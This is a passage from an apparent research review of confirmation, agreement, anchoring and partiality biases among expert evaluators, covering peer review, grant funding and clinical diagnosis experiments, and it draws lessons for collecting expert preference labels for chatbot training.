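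Only about 74 of the parapsychologists (38 per cent) and 39 of the sceptics (30 per cent) replied. With about ten sceptics for each version of the report, the comparison between the camps is imprecise. People who join an organisation to promote or debunk telepathy may also hold firmer views than a typical specialist. Koehler's other study, a laboratory experiment, tested advanced graduate students in the sciences instead of such activists. It found the same agreement effect, which was larger among students with stronger prior beliefs.

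The written comments in the survey showed a different pattern from the scores. Most were negative, and the good reports did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the poor ones. The sceptics, whose scores depended more on the result, were less critical of good reports than of poor ones, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. A developer who asks expert raters for written reasons should therefore not assume that those reasons explain the scores.

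*Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich, Schott and Burger, 2010) used a much larger sample of 711 psychologists. In an online experiment, each psychologist answered questions about their beliefs, including belief in astrology, and rated one of twelve short abstracts. Each abstract described an attempt to predict 40 behaviours, such as how much alcohol people drink. Half the abstracts used the positions of the sun and planets as predictors, and half used the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology. The attempt either worked or failed, and the method was of high, medium or low quality.

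The numbers were nearly identical across the two topics. The main predictors were significantly related to 15 of the 40 behaviours in the successful versions and to two in the failed versions. The psychologists tended to rate the quality of astrological research higher when the predictions failed. This preference depended on the topic, so a general preference for success or for failure cannot explain it.

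The low-quality abstracts wrongly listed correlations as low as 0.23 as significant. With 27 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A psychologist who noticed this would have had good reason to lower the score, and the successful versions contained more of these errors than the failed ones. But the personality abstracts contained the same errors, so these errors cannot explain why the effect of the result depended on the topic.

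### A taste for positive results

The best-known medical experiment, Emerson and colleagues (2010), was led by Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, and did not measure beliefs. Science News' *Journal bias* reported the findings when Leopold presented them at a conference. The team wrote two versions of a manuscript about an invented trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after joint replacement or spine surgery. In this fictional trial, all patients received a dose before the operation, and half received antibiotics for another 24 hours. One version of the manuscript reported that one treatment was better, and the other version reported no clear difference.

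The team chose this question because surgeons were debating it and either answer would matter to patients. Of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, 210 returned a review. They recommended publication of 97 per cent of the positive manuscripts and 80 per cent of the others. The gap was much wider at one journal (98 and 71 per cent) than at the other (97 and 90 per cent), where it was not statistically significant.

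Reviewers also gave the methods section a higher average score in the positive version, 8.24 against 7.53, although it was identical in both. The team had planted five errors in both manuscripts. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, so even the more critical group missed more than four in five. These reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript that year, which if anything should have made them more careful.

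Some surgeons probably thought the extra antibiotics were useless and would have welcomed the finding of no difference. Because the experiment did not record what each surgeon believed, it shows their average preference for positive results but cannot show agreement bias. Discover, a science magazine, reported that a later field experiment with dummy conference submissions found a smaller preference for significant results than earlier studies had.

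Even so, such a preference could affect preference data. In the pill example, the false answer reports an effect and the true one reports that there is none. A rater with no belief about amoxicillin might find the false answer more informative for that reason alone, and so favour it without already agreeing with it or wanting to please the user.

Other experiments kept the results the same and changed something else, such as the authors' names. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) describes a study in which 119 reviewers for one orthopaedic journal read the same manuscript, either with the names and institutions of prestigious authors or without them. Reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance more often (87 per cent against 68 per cent) and rated the methods higher, but both groups found the same number of planted errors.

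Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an experiment that changed only a paper's language. Scandinavian reviewers received the paper in English or in their own language. They rated the English version stronger and missed more of the errors Riis had planted in it.

These error counts suggest that a favourable impression can raise a score in more than one way. Reviewers in Leopold's and Mahoney's studies overlooked mistakes in manuscripts whose results they liked, while the reviewers who saw famous names found mistakes as often as other reviewers but were more forgiving about them. An expert rating chatbot answers might likewise miss the absence of a safety warning in an answer she agrees with, or notice it and decide it matters little. A checklist of common omissions would help in the first case but do little in the second.

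### How much doubt a surprising result warrants

The strongest objection to all these experiments is that the reviewers may have been reasoning correctly. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* (2021) states that people should require more evidence before believing that an implausible treatment works. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, an implausible result can also be a reason to doubt the method, because a written report never shows everything about how a study was done. If a sound study would be very unlikely to produce the result, hidden error becomes a more likely explanation.

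The astrology abstracts show why this argument is strong. About two in 40 tests at the 5 per cent level will succeed by luck, which is what the failed version reported. Fifteen successes, several far beyond the usual threshold, are very hard to explain by luck. A psychologist who is confident that the planets don't affect how much people drink has to suspect leaked information, a mistake in the analysis or fraud. Any of these would make the study worse than it looked, so a lower quality score is reasonable.

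How much lower depends on the numbers, and the ones used here are invented. Suppose a reviewer reads a method that looks competent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw and a 1 per cent chance that the effect is real. A sound study gives a positive result 80 per cent of the time if the effect is real and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. A flawed study gives a positive result half the time whether or not the effect is real.

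Out of 1,000 such studies, 800 are sound. The effect is real in 8 of these, which yield 6.4 positive results, and absent in the other 792, which yield 39.6 false positives. That makes 46 positive results from sound studies. The 200 flawed studies yield another 100. So 46 of the 146 positive studies, or 32 per cent, are sound. On reading a positive result, this reviewer should lower her confidence that the method is sound from 80 per cent to 32, even though the methods section has not changed.

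| Chance that the effect is real | Chance the study is sound, before the result | After a positive result | After a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 77% | 82% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 88% |
| 1% | 80% | 32% | 88% |
| 1% | 98% | 85% | 99% |

A large difference in ratings is not enough to prove bias. A parapsychologist who gives telepathy a 50 per cent chance of being real and a sceptic who gives it 1 per cent could read the same positive report, both reason perfectly and still disagree widely about its quality.

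The main limit on this defence is that the more of the method a reviewer can check, the less a surprising result should change her opinion of it. In the last row, where she sees only a 2 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, the same surprising result lowers her confidence from 98 per cent to 85. Mahoney's result is therefore harder to excuse than the astrology one, because his reviewers were judging a simple experiment on a question that other psychologists considered open. The defence could still apply, since the table shows that even a 10 per cent prior can justify considerable doubt.

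On these numbers, Leopold's reviewers, surgeons who were evenly divided about antibiotics, should have trusted the method slightly more after a null result, but they trusted it more after a positive one. That prediction depends on how often flawed studies are assumed to find an effect. If they find one only 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because careless measurement hides real differences, confidence in the method should rise to 89 per cent after a positive result and fall to 74 per cent after a null one. A reviewer who assumes this could defend her preference for the positive manuscript.

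Even a reviewer with a justified prior can go wrong by using it twice. Among the 146 positive studies in the example, about 7.4 concern a real effect, so the sceptic's belief in the effect should rise from 1 per cent to about 5. Suppose instead that she first lowers her estimate of the study's soundness to 32 per cent because the result is implausible, then treats that figure as an independent fact about the study and weighs the result again. Her belief will rise only to about 1.6 per cent, because her doubt about the effect lowered her rating of the study, which then gave her less reason to revise that doubt. If reviewers repeat this error over many studies, a whole profession could keep a mistaken view.

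The Bayesian defence applies even more directly to expert raters than to peer reviewers, because the truth of a chatbot's answer is part of its quality. But doctors who learned the old rule about antibiotics could reason perfectly from it and still prefer the false answer. With camps like Koehler's, a developer could reverse the ratings by recruiting from one camp instead of the other, even if nobody in either was reasoning badly.

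### Telling warranted doubt from bias

An obvious test is to have reviewers rate a study before they know its result. Mahoney did this with the reviewers who were given no results. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies, with 4,010 participants, in which some people judged the quality of a politically relevant study before learning what it found and others judged it afterwards. The result cannot have affected the earlier ratings, so they serve as a benchmark. But a difference between the two sets of ratings is not enough to show bias, because the reviewer in the example above would also rightly change her rating on seeing an implausible result.

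The studies therefore also distinguished what participants believed from what they preferred to be true. A person may expect a policy to fail while hoping that it works. Only the expectation can be evidence about whether a surprising study contains a hidden flaw. Preferences and prior beliefs independently biased the unblinded evaluations, and the Bayesian defence has most trouble explaining the influence of preferences. The participants were political partisans, not experts, so it is uncertain how much of the effect would persist after professional training. Experts do have such preferences, though. A psychiatrist who has prescribed a drug for twenty years, for example, presumably hopes that it works.

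Researchers can also ask reviewers to state their beliefs as numbers. McDiarmid (2021) did this with 1,096 psychologists, who read summaries of published findings that several laboratories were about to repeat. Before seeing the new results, they estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. From these estimates, a researcher can calculate how far a person's belief should move and compare that with how far it does. McDiarmid studied belief in the findings, not ratings of quality, so an experimenter applying the method to ratings would also need to ask how likely the reviewer thinks a hidden flaw is. The table above depends heavily on that probability.

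Planted errors provide a more direct test, because whether eight children can form groups of three doesn't depend on how rewards affect motivation. A Bayesian could still argue that it is sensible to search harder for mistakes in a surprising paper. That may be a reasonable use of a reviewer's time, but it makes the comparison unfair, because errors in the less surprising paper are more likely to be missed. An experimenter can instead point out the same error to every reviewer and ask how serious it is. If reviewers consider it more serious in the version whose conclusion they disagree with, unequal searching cannot be the reason.

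*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which ethics boards received research proposals that were identical except for whose experience of discrimination they would study. The boards were more likely to reject proposals about discrimination against white men than those about discrimination against women and minorities. They gave legitimate-sounding reasons, such as a small sample, but applied them inconsistently. The proposals had no results yet, so a surprising finding could not have made the boards suspect a hidden flaw. A board might have thought one question less worth asking, but that would not justify calling the same sample too small for one proposal and large enough for another.

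Clark and colleagues point out that any single rejection of this sort would look reasonable, and that double standards often show up only when researchers compare many decisions. This is also true of preference labels. If a clinician rejects an answer because it omits a warning, her label looks sound until someone checks whether she excuses the same omission in answers she agrees with.

Doebel and Hassani (2023), in the conference poster *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, compared how psychological scientists (graduate students and faculty) and undergraduates judged hypothetical findings. Both groups recognised weak results from correlational studies, but only the scientists, helped by their training, recognised weak results from experiments. Belief in the hypothesis also influenced the scientists' evaluations more than the undergraduates'.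 This might be bias or a sensible reliance on better-informed beliefs. Either way, a panel of such scientists would be better than undergraduates at recognising weak experimental evidence, but its ratings would depend more on what its members already believed.

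## Trials and records from working peer review

Most reviewers in the experiments with altered manuscripts judged alone and had little to gain from their verdicts. In working peer review, authors answer their critics, reviewers argue with one another, and a paper may cite the reviewer's work or compete with it. Much of the best evidence on these pressures comes from computer science, where conferences review full papers and often rank above journals. Conference organisers can randomise parts of a process that involves thousands of reviewers, but researchers need a staged review or a statistical comparison to answer some questions.

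### First impressions after a correction

Many conferences let authors reply to their reviews before the final decision, but the replies rarely change much. At ACL 2018, a conference on language processing, 13 per cent of scores changed after the replies, which probably affected the decision on 6.6 per cent of papers. Anchoring is one possible reason so few scores changed. A reviewer who has given a paper 4 out of 10 might stay too close to that number after learning that she was wrong. But she might also find the reply weak, or hold the original mistake against the authors.

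Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, designed a randomised trial to exclude those other explanations. They recruited 108 researchers who had recently published in computer science, all but seven of them PhD students. Each joined a 30-minute video call and reviewed the same invented paper as if for a large AI conference. The paper's main result was an animated graph in which a rating rose from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. Half the participants saw the animation, while the rest saw only its first frame, in which the rating had reached 2.23.

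The participants thought the study was about new media in scientific papers, and the review form asked them to comment on any animated figures. When people in the frozen-graph group wrote that they had seen none, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews. The paper's authors had made no mistake, so reviewers had no reason to penalise them. If there were no anchoring, the revised scores should match those of the group that saw the working graph from the start.

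| Average score | Frozen graph, first score | Frozen graph, revised score | Working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues measured anchoring as the chance that a random score from the working-graph group would be higher than a random revised score, with ties split evenly. If reviewers don't anchor, that chance is 50 per cent. The estimate was 50.5 per cent for the overall score (95 per cent confidence interval 39.8 to 61.1) and 48.6 per cent for the evidence score (38.4 to 58.9), so they found no significant evidence of anchoring.

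This null result is more informative about the evidence score than about the overall score. Before the correction, the working-graph group had a 63.8 per cent chance of giving the higher evidence score. That figure is outside the interval found after the correction, so the reviewers can't simply have stuck to their first impressions, though they may have adjusted too little.

The frozen graph initially lowered the paper's overall score by only half a point, a difference that just missed significance at the 5 per cent level. If nobody had revised an overall score, the final comparison would have been the same, so the trial could have missed even complete anchoring on that score. Judging by the width of the intervals, a trial of this size would reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

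Of the 54 people in the frozen-graph group, 39 kept their overall score, while 22 changed their evidence score. Unsure reviewers may have anchored more. Their revised overall scores averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for unsure reviewers in the other group. Confident reviewers averaged 6.00 in both groups. But each group had only 13 unsure reviewers, and this analysis was exploratory. The main analysis also departed from the preregistered plan, which was to compare only average overall scores.

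The trial made the correction unusually easy to accept, because the new graph was unambiguous, nobody had to admit to an error of judgement, and no colleague was watching. The anchor was also the reviewer's own earlier score, whereas a rater who reads a user's claim that amoxicillin halves the pill's protection gets the anchor from someone else and may never see a correction.

### Who speaks first

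Other reviewers' opinions can also act as anchors. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, tested this during the review process of ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers score each paper independently, then discuss it online without knowing one another's names. If they herd, whoever opens the discussion will pull the decision towards their own view.

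The researchers selected 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed and divided them at random into two groups. For 755 papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer by email to open the discussion, then asked the least favourable to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers kept the mix of participants similar, so the groups differed mainly in who spoke first. None of the reviewers knew about the experiment.

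Many reviewers ignored the emails, but enough complied to create a large difference between the groups in who opened discussions. The most favourable reviewer opened 53 per cent of discussions in the first group and 9 per cent in the second. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened discussions had given an average initial score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

The conference accepted 21 per cent of the papers in the favourable-opener group and 25 per cent of the others, a difference of −4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −8 to +1). Herding would be expected to produce a positive difference. Reviewers' average scores rose by 0.01 in both groups, and the interval for the difference between the groups was −0.03 to 0.04.

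The emails, then, gave the first group an advantage of at most about one percentage point. Because the emails changed who opened fewer than half the discussions, the effect of hearing the favourable reviewer first could be larger, perhaps two or three points. This null result is much more informative than the one for anchoring, at least for borderline papers, where the researchers expected herding to matter most.

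During discussion, the reviewers who opened it moved their scores towards the average of the initial opinions, and the spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth in both groups. In earlier studies that Stelmakh and colleagues cite, discussion increased agreement within a panel but not between separate panels judging the same submission. Agreement among experts who have conferred is therefore weak evidence that they are right, even if no single member steered them.

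The ICML reviewers had also recorded their own scores in writing before they saw anyone else's. Reviewers can still be swayed after that point. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47 per cent of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. The ICML trial shows only that speaking first gave a reviewer little or no extra influence.

### Papers that cite the reviewer

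Researchers' careers depend partly on how often others cite them, so a reviewer benefits when a paper that cites her is published. She may also like to see her work used. In *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) examined whether reviewers favored papers that cited them at ICML 2020 and at EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation. The study is observational because they could not add citations to papers at random.

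Cited and uncited reviewers could give different scores because good papers may cite more work, or because cited reviewers may know more about the topic. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore compared cited and uncited reviewers of the same paper, which removes differences in quality between papers. They also adjusted for each reviewer's expertise, seniority and interest in reviewing the paper. For ICML, they also ran a stricter analysis using only pairs of reviewers who matched on all these characteristics.

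| Analysis | Papers | Reviews | Extra score from a cited reviewer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC, regression | 283 | 840 | 0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML, regression | 1,031 | 2,757 | 0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML, matched reviewers | 60 | 120 | 0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

All three intervals exclude zero, but their lower ends are close to it. On average, one extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up by 11 per cent in a ranking by score, so a fifth of a point would move it up by about 2 per cent. That would matter mostly to papers near the cutoff.

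Some of the difference may be legitimate. An uncited reviewer may rightly mark down a paper that ignores her relevant work, and she is the person most likely to notice the omission. The EC analysis excluded such cases, but the ICML regression did not. When one of the researchers checked 63 uncited ICML reviewers, three had a valid complaint of this kind. If each complaint lowered the paper's score by one point, they would explain about 0.05 of the 0.16-point difference. An earlier study at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* also found that cited reviewers gave higher scores, but concluded that they might have received better papers.

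A paper can also cite a reviewer without agreeing with her. The researchers' software searched reference lists for reviewers' names, so it counted a paper that cited a reviewer to refute her the same as one that built on her work. If agreement drives the effect, friendly citations should raise scores by more than the average and hostile ones by less. The study can't separate agreement from career interest or vanity. Both conferences concealed the authors' names, so the results do suggest that reviewers can be partial without knowing whom they are favouring.

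### Authors as judges of their own reviews

A reviewer who recommends rejecting a paper disagrees with its authors about their own work. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) asked people at NeurIPS 2022, another leading machine-learning conference, to rate the quality of its reviews. The 7,740 volunteers included authors, fellow reviewers, meta-reviewers (senior reviewers who oversee several papers) and outside specialists. They completed 24,638 evaluations, each with an overall score from 1 to 7.

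The study included a randomised trial of review length. The researchers padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755, for instance by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. They gave 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers from other papers either the original or the padded version of one review.

The padded versions averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review had a 64 per cent chance of being higher than a rating of the original (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 69), with ties split evenly. With intervals this narrow, the trial would probably have detected an effect if that chance had been above about 57 per cent.

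The rating for how fully a review covered what it should rose most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padding covered nothing new. Meta-reviewers rated the padded versions 0.39 points higher and ordinary reviewers rated them 0.58 points higher, but the intervals overlap widely, so the meta-reviewers' experience may not have reduced the bias. Reward models often treat length as a sign of quality, and these results suggest that hiring specialists as raters wouldn't prevent this.

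Goldberg and colleagues measured the effect of agreement by comparing the ratings that the same author gave to two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. They used only pairs in which the longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. At least two people other than the paper's authors also had to have rated each review, and their average ratings for the two reviews had to be within one point of each other. These criteria left 418 pairs.

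Authors rated the accepting review 1.41 points higher on average, about two and a half times the effect of padding. The accepting review had an 82 per cent chance of getting the higher rating (95 per cent confidence interval 79 to 85), again with ties split. The comparison was observational, but the sample was large enough to detect a far smaller preference.

The preference also affected ratings of specific qualities. On five-point scales, authors scored reviews that recommended acceptance 1.12 points higher for understanding the paper and 1.28 higher for supporting their claims with evidence. Asking experts to rate accuracy and evidence separately therefore doesn't stop agreement from influencing the ratings.

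Authors may be justified in rating critical reviews lower, because they know their papers better than anyone and might notice misunderstandings that other readers miss. The matching also allowed the other raters to prefer the accepting review by up to one point, so some of the 1.41-point gap could reflect real quality. But authors are equally well placed to notice when an accepting review misunderstands their paper. Among the other raters, Goldberg and colleagues saw no strong relation between a review's recommendation and its rated quality, so better quality in accepting reviews generally is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

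This comparison is close to author-coupled labelling, since the authors were judging responses to their own work. If their ratings were preference labels, the 82 per cent would correspond to a reward gap of about 1.5 under the Bradley-Terry model, compared with about 0.6 for padding. But authors also hope to be published, so a favourable review is good news to them in a way that a chatbot's agreement about a drug interaction usually isn't. That hope may have influenced their ratings, even though the ratings had no effect on acceptance. The gap could well be smaller for experts who judge answers to their own prompts.

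Despite such strong preferences among authors, two raters who ranked the same pair of reviews disagreed about which was better only 28 to 32 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random scoring. Reviewers of NeurIPS papers disagree at similar rates.

### Knowledge and partiality in research funding

Experts who judge work close to their own know more about it and often have more of a stake in it. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, were better informed about projects in their own area and also more biased towards them. The benefits of their expertise weakly outweighed the harm from their bias.

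A higher success rate for applicants close to the reviewers could come from the reviewers' knowledge or their partiality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee with no specialist in an applicant's area funds 10 per cent of weak applications and 30 per cent of strong ones. Adding a specialist who contributed only knowledge might change those rates to 5 and 35 per cent. If she also favoured her own area, raising every application's chances by five percentage points, the rates would be 10 and 40 per cent. Weak applications would do as well as they did without her, because her partiality would cancel the effect of her knowledge, while strong ones would do much better.

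Li distinguished reviewers' bias from their expertise by how each affects funding. Bias changes an applicant's chances regardless of the quality of the work, while expertise strengthens the connection between quality and funding. She therefore needed to measure the quality of applications that the NIH had rejected as well as those it had funded. A working draft of the article, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains how she did this for almost 100,000 applications. Applicants for large NIH grants often propose nearly finished work, which they may publish even without the money. Li matched the titles of applications to articles that the same applicant published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them, and counted the citations those articles received.

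Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited that applicant in the previous five years. But reviewers may cite better scientists more often, so closeness could reflect quality. To separate the two, she used the fact that permanent committee members, who serve for four years, have more influence than temporary ones. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality.

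The specialists' knowledge made up for this. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 per cent. The committees would be less biased but worse at recognising the best applications. Li also warned that favouritism between insiders could discourage newcomers from entering a field, an effect that the 3 per cent estimate doesn't include.

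The estimate depends on citations as a measure of quality, but citations reflect what other researchers found useful, which may be partly a matter of fashion. If reviewers had the same enthusiasms as the scientists who later cited the work, some of their apparent skill at judging quality would be taste they shared with those scientists.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. They worked with a US medical school that was awarding grants for research on an endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside that field and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

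Evaluators tended to give lower scores to proposals closer to their expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, a large effect given that scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 after adjusting for the proposal and the evaluator. Ranking proposals by the scores of their closest evaluators would have moved each by more than 30 places on average.

Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations. If distant evaluators were only less certain, their scores should be more scattered but no higher on average. Self-interest could raise or lower scores, since a specialist might promote her field or mark down a competitor, but the researchers concluded that it did not fit the detailed pattern of scores. They favoured the third explanation, that specialists notice more in a proposal and that most of the extra things they notice are problems. For example, a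 general reader can appreciate the promise of a new treatment, while an endocrinologist also sees why the proposed hormone test won't work.

The researchers describe this as a bias, but they acknowledge that the specialists may have been seeing real faults. Without a measure of the proposals' true quality, they could not tell whether the specialists were too harsh or everyone else was too generous. Highly novel proposals also received lower scores, which suggests that expertise does not guarantee fair evaluation of ideas outside the established approach.

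### Why closeness raised funding chances but lowered scores

The two studies measured closeness differently. Li counted reviewers as close if they had cited the applicant, which usually means they had found the applicant's work useful. Boudreau and colleagues measured how much a proposal's subject overlapped with the evaluator's expertise, and a rival or a sceptic can have as much overlap as an ally. Li's measure therefore probably picked out more reviewers who were already sympathetic.

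The reviewers also had different opportunities to help applicants. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were, discussed the stronger applications together and then voted, so a sympathetic member could persuade the rest of the committee. Li saw only the committee's final score, which includes the effect of any such advocacy. Evaluators at the medical school gave individual scores and had nobody to persuade. Boudreau and colleagues caution that committee dynamics and the lack of blinding make it hard to attribute the NIH result to intellectual distance alone.

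Blinding is probably not the whole explanation, because reviewers at ICML and EC favoured papers that cited them even though they did not know who wrote the papers. The stage of the work may also matter. NIH applicants often had substantial preliminary results, whereas the medical school asked for new ideas and hypotheses. A specialist can probably find more gaps in an early idea, so her knowledge would lower its score more.

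Raters of chatbot answers usually work in conditions closer to those at the medical school. They don't know the author, have no grant to award and often score alone. Specialists might therefore judge answers in their own field more harshly than other raters do. In preference data, though, harshness that applies equally to both answers cancels out, so a cardiologist who takes a point off every answer about heart failure would still prefer the same ones.

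The same is true of Li's bias towards a reviewer's own area if both answers belong to that area. The specialist is still better at telling good answers from bad, which is the main reason a developer would hire her. But many questions divide a field into camps. If a psychiatrist who specialises in medication compares an answer recommending a drug with one recommending talking therapy, only the first is close to her own work. Any partiality towards her speciality then affects the label, as does her knowledge of the drug.

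## Clinical case experiments and hospital records

A doctor whose patient suggests a diagnosis is in much the same position as a rater reading a prompt that makes a claim. Both get someone else's opinion before forming their own, and may know far more about the subject than that person does. In clinical studies, researchers can observe how another person's belief affects an expert, whereas the peer reviewers mostly brought their own beliefs to the manuscript.

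Doctors could be more vulnerable than raters because a doctor has to think of the alternative unaided, while a rater usually sees it written out in the competing answer. If the woman taking amoxicillin asks her doctor how long to use condoms, he has no competing answer to remind him that her premise might be false. But he can examine her and is responsible for the result, which should make him more careful.

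### A diagnosis suggested by the patient

Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues (2025), in *Impacto del sesgo de anclaje en la toma de decisiones diagnósticas médicas*, tested whether a patient's suggestion of a serious diagnosis would influence physicians judging written cases. Martínez and Martínez report that it did, with a regression coefficient of 1.396 (p = 0.016). If the coefficient comes from a logistic regression, the usual model for a yes-or-no outcome, the suggestion multiplied the odds of the outcome by about four. The p-value would then imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.3 to 13, so the effect could be anything from slight to very large.

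Doctors who are influenced by a patient's suggestion are not necessarily biased. Patients know things about themselves that a short case description leaves out, and a doctor who ignored their suggestions would sometimes miss a correct one. Doctors would show bias more clearly if they kept to the suggestion when the later findings pointed to a different diagnosis.

Martínez and Martínez accept the result but dispute its explanation. Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues attributed it to anchoring, but a suggested diagnosis, unlike a random number, names a disease whose signs the doctor can look for. Suppose a patient with headaches says she fears a brain tumour. Anchoring and confirmation bias may both lead to the same unnecessary scan. A doctor who anchors starts with too high an estimate of the chance of a tumour and lowers it too little as reassuring findings come in. A doctor with confirmation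 bias might start with a sensible estimate but ask mostly about symptoms that tumours cause, and take a vague answer about blurred vision as a yes.

The experiment also did not record what the physicians suspected before they learned of the patient's suggestion, so it is impossible to tell whether the suggestion changed an existing opinion or led them to form their first one.

### The proposed two-by-two design

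To separate the two biases, Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment that independently varies whether the cue is relevant to the diagnosis and whether doctors list possible diagnoses before or after receiving the cue. Their design would give four groups in the headache case.

| Cue | Doctor lists diagnoses first | Doctor lists diagnoses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: this is the 47th patient of the day | Lists causes of headache, then learns the number | Learns the number, then lists causes |
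| Meaningful: the patient suggests a tumour | Lists causes, then hears the suggestion | Hears the suggestion, then lists causes |

Comparing the two neutral groups would test for anchoring alone, and comparing the two meaningful groups would test whether a suggestion works differently on a doctor who already has some diagnoses in mind. A fifth group would receive no cue.

The neutral comparison may be less informative than it looks, because the number 47 could raise a doctor's estimate of the percentage chance of a tumour but gives her no reason to choose a tumour over migraine. Doctors in the experiment would need to give percentages as well as diagnoses. Even a clear effect would show only that doctors can anchor on a number, and a patient's suggestion might still influence them in some other way. Doctors who list diagnoses first could also become committed to their own list and resist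 the patient's suggestion out of stubbornness.

Records of how doctors reach a diagnosis could provide more direct evidence. If doctors mostly order tests that could support the patient's suggestion and neglect tests for the alternatives, Martínez and Martínez would attribute this to confirmation bias. They also suggest recording what doctors say as they think aloud and how long they take.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used the time students spent on cases to test two explanations of diagnostic bias. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 written cases, some with a conspicuous but misleading finding at the beginning or end. Students should spend less time on a case if the finding makes them settle on a diagnosis too soon, and more if it makes them weigh rival diagnoses. The researchers attribute the bias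 to settling too soon, though practising doctors might behave differently.

For preference data, the lack of a record of raters' prior beliefs matters more than distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias. A developer could ask raters about amoxicillin before showing them the prompt, then check whether those who already knew the guidance still preferred the answer that accepts the false premise. If they did, their own beliefs could not be the reason, and the likely cause would be the premise or a wish to please the user.

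### Suggestions from records and colleagues

Doctors often get a suggested answer from a colleague's notes rather than from the patient. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians, scenarios that included a value from an earlier assessment. Their estimates stayed too close to that value, and the size of the bias did not differ significantly by level of training. With the sample split across several levels, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no sign that training removes the bias. The title of *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* states a similar conclusion about specialists, that radiologists can overlook breast cancer in mammograms when they have earlier diagnostic information.

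Doctors may not become warier of a source that has misled them. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, 38 residents (doctors in specialist training) evaluated eight cases with suggested diagnoses. Half the residents saw four correct suggestions and then four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. Both groups tended to accept suggestions, including wrong ones. The residents had more experience with the diseases in the wrong suggestions than with those in the correct ones, so unfamiliarity with the diseases does not explain why they accepted the wrong suggestions. But residents who did not realise the early suggestions were wrong had no reason to distrust the later ones.

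However, *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which physicians became more accurate when researchers suggested diagnoses to consider before the physicians started testing their own ideas. The 2022 study looked for the reason but found no clear and consistent effect of early suggestions on how physicians reasoned. The effect on accuracy may depend on whether the suggestion offers several possibilities or asserts one, as a prompt with a false premise does. Martínez and Martínez also note that an anchor can improve a doctor's estimate if it accurately states how common the disease is.

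The physicians' confidence had a much clearer effect. Kourtidis and colleagues found that when physicians were very sure of their initial diagnosis, they looked for less information, evaluated it in a more biased way and changed their minds less often. Some of this could be reasonable, because a doctor who is right to be confident doesn't need to search for long, but the biased evaluation is harder to excuse. If professional training makes raters more confident in their first opinion of an answer, it may also make them weigh the evidence against that opinion less fairly.

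### Heart failure in the triage note

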